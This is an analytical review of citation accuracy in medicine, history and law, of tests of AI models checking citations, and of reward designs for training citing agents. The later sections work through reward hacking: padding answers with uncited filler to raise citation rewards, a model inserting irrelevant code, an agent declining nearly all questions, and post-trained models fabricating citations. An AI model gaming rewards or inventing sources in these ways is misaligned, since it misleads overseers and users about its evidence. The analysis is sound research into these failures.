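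Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, showed each of 2,648 authors a real citation of their own work and asked whether the work supported the citing statement. The answers were "fully" for 62.4 percent, "partially" for 29.5 percent, "unrelated" for 6.5 percent and "contradicts" for 1.6 percent. Asked separately, 16.6 percent disagreed that the citation was appropriate.

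Depending on what counts as an error, this survey gives an error rate of 8 percent (unrelated or contradictory), 17 percent (inappropriate) or 38 percent (anything short of full support). The first two are close to Baethge and Jergas' rates for major errors and for all errors. Authors can also be forgiving, since 44 percent of those who thought the citation oversimplified their work still found it appropriate. A weakness of the survey is that only about 2 percent of the people invited replied, partly because spam filters blocked the invitations.

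Any single rate of citation accuracy depends on where researchers draw the line on a continuous scale. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) used software to score 13 million citing sentences from 1 to 5 for how closely they reflect the cited claim. Most scored around 3.5, with few at either end. A middling score may mean that the citing author distorted the source or only paraphrased it to suit a new context.

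### History journals

The evidence on historians is much thinner. In *Selected Citations from American Historical Review, Economic History Review, Isis*, Cumberledge, Smith and Riley (2021) checked citations from those three journals, the *Journal of Global History* and the *Journal of Interdisciplinary History*, all leading journals. They graded each citation by whether the source fully, partially or not at all substantiated the claim, and found an error rate of 24.27 percent. The 146 references to books were 39 percent of the total, so the whole sample was about 375, which gives a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way.

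The researchers think the true error rate is probably higher, because historians cite some sources in ways that are hard to check. They left out any book reference to 100 pages or more, and authors who cite that loosely may well be less accurate than average. Cumberledge told The College Fix, in *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*, that the main cause seemed to be "simple negligence". For instance, some authors copied the wrong number from a table, and others apparently took a claim and its reference from another writer without reading the original.

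Citations to archives are even harder to check. The historian Douma, in *History’s Footnote Problem*, calls an error rate of 25 percent "high, but not improbable" and describes trying to check two footnotes. An article cited letters of 1916 and 1920 involving Augustus Schade, a minister Douma knew had died in 1913. The notes gave a volume number in a record group that fills thousands of boxes and has no overall numbering by volume. Douma leafed through thousands of documents at the US National Archives without finding Schade's name. He suspects that the letters exist and that the article's author mixed up his notes. Such footnotes are hard to classify when compiling an error rate, because the faulty references make the claims impossible to test.

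A grade of "not substantiated" can also be unfair to historians. They use footnotes to give evidence, recommend background reading and name scholars who disagree, but they have no equivalent of *see generally* or *but see* to distinguish these uses. A checker who expects every source to prove the sentence could reject a note that does what its author intended. Copying the wrong number from a table is still an error.

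### Disagreement between legal citators

The law librarian Paul Hellyer tested how far three legal citators agree. He started with 73 decisions that a federal appeals court published in January 1984. For these, Shepard's, KeyCite or Bloomberg's BCite listed 357 later decisions as treating one of the 73 negatively. Hellyer read the later decisions and compared his own assessment with the citators' labels. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, and Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) give the main results:

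| Result | Relationships |
|---|---|
| At least one citator found negative treatment | 357 |
| All three found negative treatment | 53 (15%) |
| All three agreed on the type of negative treatment | 40 (11%) |

Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite more than two-thirds. BCite therefore accounts for much of the disagreement, but a third is still a high error rate for services that lawyers depend on. The Supreme Court later overruled four of the cases in the sample. Each citator mislabelled at least one of them, and one mislabelled three. A citator that misses an overruling may then also mislabel the decisions that relied on the overruled case.

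Hellyer looked only at relationships that at least one citator had marked as negative, so these figures don't mean that a third of all citator labels are wrong. The three citators probably agree much more often about ordinary, favourable citations. But he could not count negative treatment that all three had missed. He showed the results to the three companies before publication and answered some of their objections in the article. He responded to the suggestion that the labels are matters of opinion by arguing that citators cannot be both idiosyncratic and reliable.

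The test dates from 2018, and the services may have improved since. The newer comparisons come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. LexisNexis owns Shepard's, and Filevine wants to replace both Shepard's and KeyCite with its own AI citator.

### Whether cite-checking reduces errors

Law reviews should be the best place to test whether systematic checking works, because their students look up every source. Dewey and Zopfi-Jordan's *Mitigating Citation Errors in the Interlibrary Loan System* describes American law reviews as a rare exception to the high rates of citation errors in most disciplines. However, an accurately cited source can still fail to support the claim, and no published study appears to have measured how many of these quotation errors cite-checking removes.

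The research would not be difficult. Independent readers could check a sample of the footnotes in the authors' original drafts and in the published versions.

The evidence so far is anecdotal. In *Cite Checking Books*, the law professor Blackman (2017) writes that after years of dealing with law reviews, he was shocked to find that book publishers, including a prestigious academic press, check the form of references but not their substance. He had to check a book of more than 250,000 words himself. Law reviews' cite-checking also has gaps. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Law Review Article Accuses Louisana Supreme Court Justices* discusses a *Tulane Law Review* article with serious errors in its data. As far as the review's editor knew, the students had not checked the database behind the article, and law reviews generally check only the citations in the text.

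### What the errors do to training data

Published articles contain millions of sentences with references, which a developer could use as training data by hiding each reference, asking a model to supply one and rewarding it for choosing the author's. But the author's choice is sometimes wrong. If 17 of every 100 citations are faulty, a model that makes no faulty citations can match the author's choice in at most 83.

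| Error rate | Most that an error-free model can match |
|---|---|
| Major errors in medicine, 8.0% | 92% |
| All errors in medicine, 16.9% | 83% |
| History journals, 24.27% | 76% |

The first row is the fairest comparison for a model that has to pick a source, because an author who misreports a number has often still cited the right paper. The real maximum would be lower in every row, since many claims have several good sources and the model might choose a different one than the author did.

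The maximum matters less than the fact that a model can exceed it by reproducing errors. A second model that learned to reproduce half of the 17 errors could match 91.5 citations out of 100, and the developer would rank it above the model that made none.

A language model can't easily learn to imitate random citation errors, such as a misread number, but it can learn habitual ones. Wakeling and colleagues describe an extreme case. Andreas Stang published a commentary criticizing a scale for rating the quality of medical studies, and when he and two co-authors later examined indirect quotations of it, 98 percent presented it as supporting the scale's use. A model trained on articles that cite it this way would learn the opposite of what the commentary argues. One of Wakeling and colleagues' respondents thought another author had cited the respondent's paper only because its title contained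 the word "transporter". Language models also choose sources by matching words, and training on such citations would reinforce this tendency.

It would be better to have people check published citations and label the results. The quotation errors they found would serve as examples of what to avoid, and would be more realistic than the altered claims that Verma, and Demir and Canbaz, had to create. Cumberledge and colleagues' spreadsheet is already a small collection of such labeled citations. Some labels would still be unreliable, because even careful checkers would disagree about roughly 8 quotations in 100.

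### Prescribed procedure and ordinary practice

These error rates reflect scholars' failures to follow their own rules. In Perspectives on History (2013), David Lowenthal recalled a 1950 seminar at the University of Wisconsin in which students checked every quotation, name, date and page number in their professors' essays. They counted error rates that were seldom below 50 percent and often as high as 80. Most of the mistakes were trivial, such as a misspelled name, and the students at first thought them forgivable.

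Worse, when they read the sources in full, they found that the professors had used passages that suited their arguments and ignored contrary evidence in the same source, often in the same sentence. Lowenthal blamed this largely on the failure to reread sources before publication. He therefore spent an extra week in the National Archives rereading some 1,500 diplomatic despatches for his thesis, but admitted that historians, himself included, could never keep this up throughout a busy career.

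Scholars who find such errors rarely do anything about them. In Wakeling and colleagues' survey, 46.4 percent of authors had seen their work cited inappropriately and never acted, while 11.3 percent had complained at least once. Several who complained got no correction. Authors have little reason to object, because even a mistaken citation raises their citation count.

The usual remedies are to read the whole paper rather than the abstract, cite the original study, put each reference next to its claim, and have editors spot-check citations. Baethge and Jergas observe that people have recommended these for years without improvement. They suggest that journals might ask authors to state in writing that their quotations are correct, much as Florida now does with court filings.

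This evidence is a strong reason not to treat published footnotes as a standard for AI to imitate. It is a weaker reason to reject the procedures, because many of the errors arose when authors skipped them. But procedures that experts seldom follow have little track record, and cite-checking has no measured benefit, so its supporters have to rely on common sense. Their best reply is that scholars skip the checks mainly because they lack time. Smith and Cumberledge needed two months to check their sample, and a program could reread Lowenthal's despatches in minutes. Rereading would help only if the program noticed what the draft had left out or got wrong.

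## Whether machines can do the checking

A program is fast enough to check every reference, but the checks range from looking up a title in a catalogue, which takes almost no judgement, to deciding how far to believe a witness, which takes a great deal. The tasks below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. Most of the tests used models that developers have since replaced with much better ones, so a low score from 2025 is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

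### Confirming that a source exists

Most of this checking doesn't require a language model. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tests references in BibTeX, a format that keeps the author, title, year and other details in separate fields. Simple text matching settled 94.1 percent of the fields. An LLM judge labelled the others, and a human agreed with 419 of the 521 labels in a sample. When they disagreed, the judge was usually harsher. If a reference gave the identifier of a preprint instead of the published article, the human recognised two versions of the same work and counted a partial match.

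Failing to find a source is weaker evidence than finding one. Demir and Canbaz looked for 329 court decisions in CourtListener, a free database, and could get the text of only 239. The other 90 were real, but the database didn't have them yet or couldn't interpret their citations. A program that treated every missing case as invented would have been wrong about all 90.

### Putting a reference in the right form

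In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl (2025) tested five leading models in spring 2025 on 866 exercises based on workbooks for law students. Each exercise supplied the details of a source and asked for all or part of a citation in *Bluebook* style. For example, a Missouri case in volume 596 of the *South Western Reporter*, third series, should be cited as "596 S.W.3d 120", and a model that wrote "596 S.W. 120" got no credit. Although Dahl ignored italicization errors, the models got only 69 to 74 percent of the exercises fully right.

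| Part of the citation | Exercises | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, reporter and page of a case | 160 | 96% |
| Court and date | 181 | 90% |
| Names of the parties | 207 | 78% |
| Federal statutes in print | 37 | 57% |
| Signals | 20 | 34% |
| Books, articles and other secondary sources | 49 | 29% |
| Statutes in electronic form | 20 | 10% |

Some of the models' success with cases came from memory. Three of the five did worse when Dahl replaced the real page numbers with random ones. Reading a public-domain version of the rules helped only a little, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 71 to 77 percent.

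A reader could still have found the source from most of the faulty citations. A few errors were more serious. One model marked a decision as reversed by a higher court but omitted the words "on other grounds", so a reader would wrongly think the court had rejected the cited point. Ordinary software could avoid many formatting errors by assembling each citation from stored fields, though Dahl knew of no program that covered the whole manual.

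### Finding a source for a claim

*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that searches for the paper a sentence should cite. It can search titles, abstracts and full texts, and request the sentences around the claim. The researchers tested it on CiteME, a set of 130 excerpts from computer science papers with one citation removed from each. Using the model DeepSeek-R1, the agent chose the paper the author had cited 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for people. With GPT-4o, an earlier agent scored 35.4 percent and CiteGuard scored 45.1 percent, so both the better search tools and the better model helped.

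An agent that picks the same paper as the author has found one that a specialist thought relevant. The paper may still not support the sentence, because authors often cite papers that don't. The agent may also pick a different paper that supports the sentence just as well. Choi and colleagues therefore asked experts whether the agent's other suggestions offered evidence at least as strong as the original citation. When they also counted the suggestions that the experts accepted, the score with another model, Kimi-K2, rose from 59.7 to 71.6 percent.

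The near-human result may not carry over to other fields. With Kimi-K2, the agent found the author's choice for 55 percent of 20 physics and mathematics excerpts, but for only 28 percent of 20 biomedicine excerpts.

Finding the right passage is easier when the documents are already at hand. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 69 percent of cases, the top choice of a simple word-matching program was a passage that people had marked as supporting the answer, compared with 3 percent for random choice. But such a program can just as easily pick a passage that contradicts the claim, since supporting and contradicting passages use much the same words.

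### Judging whether a source supports a claim

The most realistic tests use scholars' real mistakes. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024), life-science students checked 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited medical articles and found fault with 39 percent. That is far above the usual error rate, partly because they counted a citation as faulty if it was unclear what the author was citing. In February 2024, GPT-4 recognised 90 percent of the accurate citations in the test but hardly any of those that misreported a relevant source.

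Part of the difficulty was finding the evidence. When a search program picked the 20 sentences it ranked most relevant in a cited article, they included only about half of those the students had marked. When a smaller model trained for the task was given the marked sentences instead, its F1 score rose from 0.59 to 0.73.

A second project by some of the same researchers shows that the number of errors a model catches can depend heavily on how much of the cited article it is given. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu tested Gemini 1.5 Pro between November 2024 and January 2025, giving it either the whole cited article or only the five most relevant sentences. It caught 55 of 220 faulty citations with the whole article and 113 with the five sentences. Its overall accuracy was 69 percent both times,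 so with the five sentences it must also have wrongly flagged roughly 58 more sound citations.

They then ran the five-sentence version on 2,898 other citations, and it flagged 34 percent of them. That is twice the error rate Baethge and Jergas found by pooling human checks, but the checker is too unreliable to establish the real rate.

GPT-4 was too lenient in the medical test, but GPT-4o was far too strict when Choi and colleagues asked it whether papers were the right ones to cite. It never accepted a wrong paper, but it accepted only 17 percent of the right ones when it saw just the abstract, and 36 to 38 percent when it saw the full text. Goo and colleagues measured this difference in strictness for five checkers, using 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled:

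| Checker | Supported claims it accepts | Unsupported claims it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

When these checkers scored the same AI-written answers about scientific papers, the share of citations they marked as unsupported ranged from about 3 to 18 percent. Much of the difference came from the strict checkers rejecting good citations. Three of the checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad, with one accepting 60 to 80 percent of those that another flagged. A published rate of unsupported citations therefore means little without the name of the checker that produced it.

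Goo and colleagues' remedy is to set the checker's threshold using examples that people have labelled. The checker gives each citation a score for how likely it is to be supported, and an auditor decides what share of unsupported citations it is acceptable to miss:

```
n = number of unsupported citations in the labelled examples
a = acceptable share of misses
k = (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up

Flag every citation whose score is no higher than
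the kth lowest score among the n examples.
```

Suppose there are 99 examples and the auditor will accept missing 10 percent, so *k* is 90. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being flagged. This is true even if the checker is poor, but a poor checker will also flag many good citations.

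The guarantee fails if the new errors are harder to spot than the examples used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues first used irrelevant passages from the same paper as examples of bad citations. A threshold meant to catch 90 percent of these caught only 37 percent of a more difficult set, in which the passages were on topic but didn't support the claim. Resetting the threshold with difficult examples restored the guarantee, but left people with more citations to review.

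Some LLM judges agree closely with people. Seo and colleagues compared theirs with the majority view of three annotators on five classification tasks and found kappas of 0.79 to 0.88. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), an LLM judge of citations in Chinese legal reports agreed with a legal expert at 0.82. These tasks may have been clearer than checking the medical citations. Seo and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another at 0.81 or better, whereas the students who checked the medical citations reached only 0.31 before they discussed their differences.

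### Classifying how a source bears on a claim

Choosing a citation signal requires finer judgement than deciding whether a source supports a claim. The models Dahl tested averaged 34 percent on signals. One wrote *see* where the answer was *cf.*, presenting an analogy as clear support for the claim. The test had only 20 exercises, so it gives a rough idea of their ability.

Demir and Canbaz ran a larger test on the labels that citators give to later decisions, using 239 relationships from Hellyer's study. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right group out of five broad ones 79.1 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini did best with the detailed labels, at 67.7 percent. Both models date from 2025. The table shows how many relationships in each broad group Gemini 2.5 Flash identified, and some relationships belong to two groups.

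| Group | Severity | Relationships | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated, such as overruled or reversed | 5 | 30 | 70% |
| Criticized or questioned | 4 | 49 | 55% |
| Limited or distinguished | 3 | 156 | 80% |
| Conflict noted | 2 | 16 | 75% |
| Neutral | 1 | 10 | 50% |

The overall scores are misleadingly high because one group is so common. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would be right 65 percent of the time. Accuracy was poor on rare labels. GPT-5-mini recognised two of the six decisions labelled "overruled", four of the 36 labelled "criticized", and none of the nine labelled "questioned".

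Some mistakes matter more than others, so Demir and Canbaz also averaged the distance between the model's answer and the correct one on the severity scale. Taking an invalidated case for a neutral one counts as four points, while taking a criticized case for a distinguished one counts as one. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.39, while the program with only one answer would average between about 0.4 and 0.6, depending on how one counts relationships with several acceptable labels. The scale also gives the same penalty for mistaking an overruled case for a neutral one as for the reverse, although the first mistake could lose a lawyer the case and the second would only waste a few minutes of reading.

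On the detailed labels, GPT-5-mini made errors about as often as Shepard's and KeyCite did in Hellyer's study. The model had an easier task, however, because the researchers told it which case to look for in a particular decision, whereas a citator has to search all new decisions for such relationships.

### Weighing historical evidence

Tests of historical ability give strikingly different results. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compares five of them and finds that scores collapse under three changes:

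- from questions that may have been in the models' training data to questions that were not
- from Western history to the rest of the world
- from multiple-choice questions to open-ended answers

A model can therefore score highly because a question is familiar. Hutchinson concludes that the leading models cannot do historical reasoning, but the paper dates from late 2025 and later results are mixed.

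*Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the history papers of the Polish school-leaving exam, which consist largely of open questions and essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2 percent, while human candidates averaged 44.1 percent. The models may have seen the exam papers and official answers online, but memorisation alone would not explain why they did worst on questions about recent Polish history.

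In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on China's imperial examinations. On the questions of terms, facts and reasoning, the best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 28 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 scored 11. These results contradict the Polish ones less than they seem to, because the Polish exam tests what an 18-year-old should know, whereas the Chinese benchmark has an average of 27 specific criteria for each question and deducts points for errors. The percentages therefore don't show how much harder one set of questions is than the other.

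The individual failures are more informative than the totals. One Polish question asked which of three quoted documents was written first. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 got full marks in every attempt, GPT-5.4 got a point in one attempt out of three, and the other four models got nothing. On a similar question, six of the eight models ordered the texts by the events they described instead of by when each author wrote. That mistake could lead a historian to treat a late account of an early event as an early source.

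The Chinese test included criteria for integrating different viewpoints, which Gao, Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of whether a model can resolve conflicting records. Most models met no more than 12 percent of these criteria, and the best met 23 percent. Historians who could consult books did far better than the models on terms and facts, but the models were competitive on the reasoning questions.

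Essays can also get good marks despite poor reasoning. Some Polish essay topics called for an argument against a given thesis, and GPT-5.4 failed to do this in two-thirds of its attempts. Essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, and those that argued the right side averaged 14.69.

Newer models have done very well on more clerical work with historical documents. On one test in the Humanities Data Benchmark of RISE, a research service at the University of Basel, models correct data from eighteenth-century English newspapers. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored up to 98.6 out of 100 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 97.6. Correcting a transcription is useful preparation for source criticism, but the model doesn't have to decide whether the newspaper was right.

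### Machine error and expert disagreement

Inconsistency in experts' judgements limits how closely any checker can match them. The students who checked the medical citations agreed so little that, if they had only had to choose between "accurate" and "faulty", any two would have agreed on about two citations in three. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 69 percent compares reasonably well with that, but a checker that called every citation accurate, and so caught no errors, would have been right for 61 percent of the full collection.

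Agreement also falls as the question gets broader. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked experts which of several AI-written research reports they preferred. The experts agreed with one another 55 percent of the time, and an LLM judge agreed with them 52 percent of the time.

People's mistakes are more varied than machines', so the two aren't interchangeable even when their error rates are similar. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three human annotators scored AI-written legal reasoning about human rights cases. The LLM judges agreed with one another far more than the humans did, but their shared scoring pattern didn't match human judgement. A second model may repeat the first one's mistake, so it may be a weaker check than a second human reader, who can often catch what the first reader missed.

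The judges and annotators ranked the three versions of the system in the same order. The BibTeX study likewise ranked models in the same order with and without its LLM judge. An imperfect judge is therefore safer to use for comparing systems than for checking a particular footnote.

### What to delegate

Programs can look up sources, compare reference details and match quotations word for word. People then need to check only the failures, where a missing record may be a gap in the database. Software can also handle formatting, because most formatting mistakes do little harm.

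Machines are suited to finding sources and judging whether they support a claim, if people read a sample of the results. The sample must include citations the checker accepted, because a lenient checker accepts many bad ones that nobody would otherwise see. For the same reason, a lawyer shouldn't rely on a model alone to establish that a case is still good law. The best model in Demir and Canbaz's test missed nine of the 30 invalidated cases, and one missed case can be enough to lose a lawsuit. Newer models may well do better, but someone has to repeat the test to find out.

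There is no adequate test of whether a machine can check analogies or the weighing of conflicting sources. The Chinese benchmark excludes questions too contested to have stable criteria, and Demir and Canbaz left out the ambiguous cases. These exclusions make scoring easier, but they remove the cases in which checking takes the most judgement.

A better test would give several historians the same conflicting accounts of the deaths in Aldmere and ask each to write down which they believed, how strongly and why. A model would do well if its answer fell within the range of theirs and it gave reasons they accepted, and badly if it was certain where they disagreed.

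## Whether rewarding citations produces sourcing or only its appearance

A program that scores citations can also train a model, which may learn to find better evidence or may learn only to write sentences that score well.

### How a citation reward works

The 8-billion-parameter research model in *DR Tulu* answers each training question several times, running its own searches each time. The training program then applies the two checks described earlier to each report. The format score is the share of cited identifiers that match a stored snippet of text, or 0 if the report cites nothing. To check support, the LLM judge reads all the snippets cited for a claim together and gives the claim 1, 0.5 or 0. An uncited claim gets 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it does.

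The judge also scores relevance, giving 1 if the snippets have something to do with the claim and 0 if they don't. An uncited claim gets 1 for relevance. The program then combines the scores:

```
claim score     = 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance)
                  (0 if both are 0)
support score   = average of all the claim scores
citation reward = 0.6 × support score + 0.4 × format score
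```

Other rewards cover the report's content, its layout and the number of searches. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares the reports on the same question and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

### How padding raises the reward

*DEEPRUBRIC*, which trains a model of the same size, also gives support a weight of 0.6 and format 0.4. The four-sentence answer about cholera in Aldmere, which scored 55 percent on citation F1 earlier, does better under this kind of reward:

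| Sentence | Sources cited | Support | Relevance | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera killed 212 people in Aldmere in 1849. | Reed, census | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The sickness appeared first in Mill Street, which had 310 residents in 1851. | Reed, census | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The board of health closed the street's pump in September, and the deaths stopped within a week. | Minutes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
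| Neighbouring towns had fewer deaths. | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

```
support score   = (1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0) / 4 = 0.67
format score    = 3 / 3                  = 1
citation reward = 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1   = 0.80
```

Citing the unnecessary census for the first sentence does not lower the score here, because the judge reads the two sources together. The half-supported third sentence also still receives most of its marks.

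Suppose the model adds four sentences like "It is worth looking at these events more closely." Each gets a claim score of 1 because none needs a citation. The support score rises to (2.67 + 4) / 8, or 0.83, and the reward to 0.90, although the answer has no new evidence and the unsupported sentence is still there. A report containing only such sentences would get 0.60.

DeepRubric replaces the simple format score with one that also depends on how many sources the report cites and how evenly it spreads them:

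```
format score = valid × meaningful × (0.7 + 0.1 × spread + 0.2 × count)

valid      = share of cited identifiers that match a stored snippet
meaningful = share of cited passages in the report that are more than a few words long
spread     = how evenly the citations are distributed, from 0 to 1
count      = number of different valid sources / 6, up to 1
```

The next table compares both versions of the reward, assuming a spread of 0.8 throughout.

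| Version of the answer | DR Tulu's reward | DeepRubric's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| With four filler sentences | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| With filler, and three more relevant sources on the first sentence | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Original without the unsupported sentence | 0.93 | 0.89 |

A careful editor might delete the unsupported sentence, which earns at least as much reward as padding. But padding after the deletion would still raise DR Tulu's reward from 0.93 to 0.97.

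The citation reward makes up a fifth of DeepRubric's total reward, so a gain of 0.10 from padding adds only 0.02 overall. But GRPO can magnify such small differences, because its standard form divides each report's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight otherwise equal reports are padded and score 0.72, while the rest score 0.70. The padded reports are then one standard deviation above the average and the others one below, just as they would be if the gap were 0.20. In practice, the reports also differ in content, which counts for half of the total, and those differences would usually outweigh the effect of padding.

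These sums show that padding would be rewarded, but not that either model learned to pad. DR Tulu also has a defence against such habits. During training, a language model compares the reports on each question and writes new scoring criteria, some of which penalise bad behaviour, such as copying retrieved text word for word to get better citation scores. In a small experiment, the model in training started putting irrelevant Python code into a survey article. New criteria penalised the code, and it became rarer. DeepRubric fixes its criteria before training starts, so it can't respond this way.

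### What the reward added

DR Tulu first learned from examples written by a stronger model, then was trained with reinforcement learning. Over the first 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, its citation precision rose from 65 to 91 percent and its citation recall from 52 to 76 percent, according to DeepRubric's comparison on questions about scientific literature.

The citation reward may have contributed little to the gains. The developers switched it off after 650 steps. They also split one training run into two branches, one with the reward on and one with it off, and the two performed about equally well. They concluded that the content criteria produced the gains. Both branches would have kept whatever the model had learned before the split, so the experiment doesn't rule out an early benefit from the reward.

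The developers also found that the models with the highest training rewards did not always do best on outside tests. They suggest this may be because a model learns the preferences of the particular judge that scores it. A good score from any such judge also does not show whether the model used its sources. Proof-of-Use tries to address this problem by tampering with search results.

### Rewarding connected evidence

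Many developers of search agents reward only a correct final answer. An agent can then guess, or check one clue and ignore the rest. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, designed a reward called CaRR to prevent this. It works on questions that contain several clues, such as: "In which town did the brother of the botanist who first described a certain orchid treat cholera patients in 1849?" A language model breaks the question into statements about people and places that the agent has to identify:

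- The physician treated cholera patients in the town in 1849.
- The physician was the botanist's brother.
- The botanist first described the orchid.

A statement counts only if the agent names every person and thing in it, cites web pages that support it, and connects it to the final answer through other supported statements. Suppose an agent answers "Aldmere" and finds good sources for the first and third statements but none for the second. Without the second statement, nothing links the botanist to Aldmere, so the third doesn't count either and the agent scores one out of three.

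Only correct answers can earn this credit:

```
reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (agent's share of statements / highest share in the group)
         if the final answer is correct
       = 0 if it is wrong
```

If another attempt in the group satisfied all three statements, it would get 1.0 and the agent above would get 0.8.

The researchers compared three versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent on questions that all three had answered correctly. The questions averaged 10.1 statements each.

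| Training | Pages cited | Statements that counted |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Examples, then a reward for correct answers | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Examples, then correct answers plus CaRR | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the agent's sourcing slightly worse. CaRR improved it, but about half of the statements still lacked a connected source.

A smaller agent was also more accurate with CaRR, correctly answering 17.5 percent of the questions in a hard web-search benchmark, compared with 14.7 percent without it. When the check for connections was removed, accuracy fell to 15.1 percent because the agent learned to find people and places that fitted single statements but had nothing to do with the answer. Accuracy fell to 13.3 percent when wrong answers also received credit. The researchers also limited the judge to 20 of the cited pages, so that an agent couldn't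 raise its score by citing everything it found.

CaRR needs questions with explicit clues that the answer must match. A question like "How bad was the outbreak?" has no such clues, but agents trained with CaRR also wrote better reports on open questions than agents trained on correct answers alone.

### Rewarding a model for declining to answer

Training that gives no reward for admitting ignorance encourages a model to guess. The obvious remedy is a small fixed reward for declining, but this can lead the model to decline almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter search agent a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. Without any training examples to start from, the agent learned to decline 99.9 percent of questions. Answering has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being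 right is above 5 percent, but declining is far easier to learn than searching.

Their alternative, AWA-RL, pays more for declining hard questions than easy ones. The researchers first measure how often an earlier version of the agent gets each question right, and then set a basic reward:

```
reward for declining = 1 − p^γ

p = earlier success rate on the question (at least 0.05)
γ = "courage" factor, between 0 and 1
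```

With γ at 0.2, the agent gets a reward of 0.45 for declining to answer a question it almost never gets right, 0.21 for one it gets right 30 percent of the time, and 0.02 for one it gets right 90 percent of the time. Training lowers these rewards if the agent declines too often across a batch of questions and raises them if it declines too rarely.

An agent trained first on examples and then in this way declined 19 percent of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 56 to 66 percent, while its accuracy on all questions fell only from 55 to 53 percent. An LLM judge also assessed the agent's citations during training, but these figures measure only its answers, so they don't show whether its citations improved.

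### Rewarding the author's own choice

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a citation from a published passage and have a 4-billion-parameter model search for the missing paper. The reward is 1 if the model selects the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise, which avoids having to judge whether the paper supports the passage. The model can select only papers that its searches have returned, so it cannot invent one.

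Training on 350 passages raised the share of correct choices from 49.4 to 59.8 percent. The 299 test passages came from later papers, and none of the missing papers was in the pool of passages used for training. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, scored 72.0 percent. Searching for the first eight significant words of each passage and submitting the top result scored 35.5 percent.

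The full collection has 7,607 passages from five computer science conferences, and the same method could supply many more. But the reward treats the author's citation as correct, and earlier sections showed how often it isn't. Choi and colleagues checked that their software had matched each passage to the right reference, but that check doesn't show whether the cited paper supports the passage.

They also kept a passage only if a search using its own words could find the cited paper. This made the task possible, but it favours papers that share vocabulary with the text citing them, which could strengthen models' tendency to match words.

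### Do trained models invent more references?

All of these rewards apply to models that can search. When a model writes from memory, a request for sources can lead it to invent them, and some researchers suspect that it learned to do this in training. Human raters and scoring models tend to give higher scores to answers that look well supported, and a fabricated citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it.

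*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this idea with 900 questions on American federal case law, science and medicine. A third called for well-known works, a third for real but little-cited works, and a third for works that do not exist. Naboulsi published the predictions and the planned analysis before putting the questions to any model.

The main test used three families of open models with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each family had four checkpoints, or versions saved at different stages of training: a base model that had only learned to continue text, a version trained on example answers, a version trained on preferences between answers, and the final release. Software extracted 40,840 citations from the twelve checkpoints' answers and looked them up in databases. An LLM judge with web access then examined the 31,980 that the databases did not confirm.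 Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including two with 72 billion parameters.

For little-cited works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8 percent in the base models to 56.7 percent in the final models. This is partly because base models seldom cite anything. One of them gave a citation in only 5 percent of its answers, compared with 76 percent for its final version.

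The clearest result came from changing the prompt and leaving the models alone:

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| The question and a request for at least two citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |
| Change in percentage points | −8.3 | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models then fabricated citations in about 45 percent of answers, compared with 74 percent when the prompt asked for citations.

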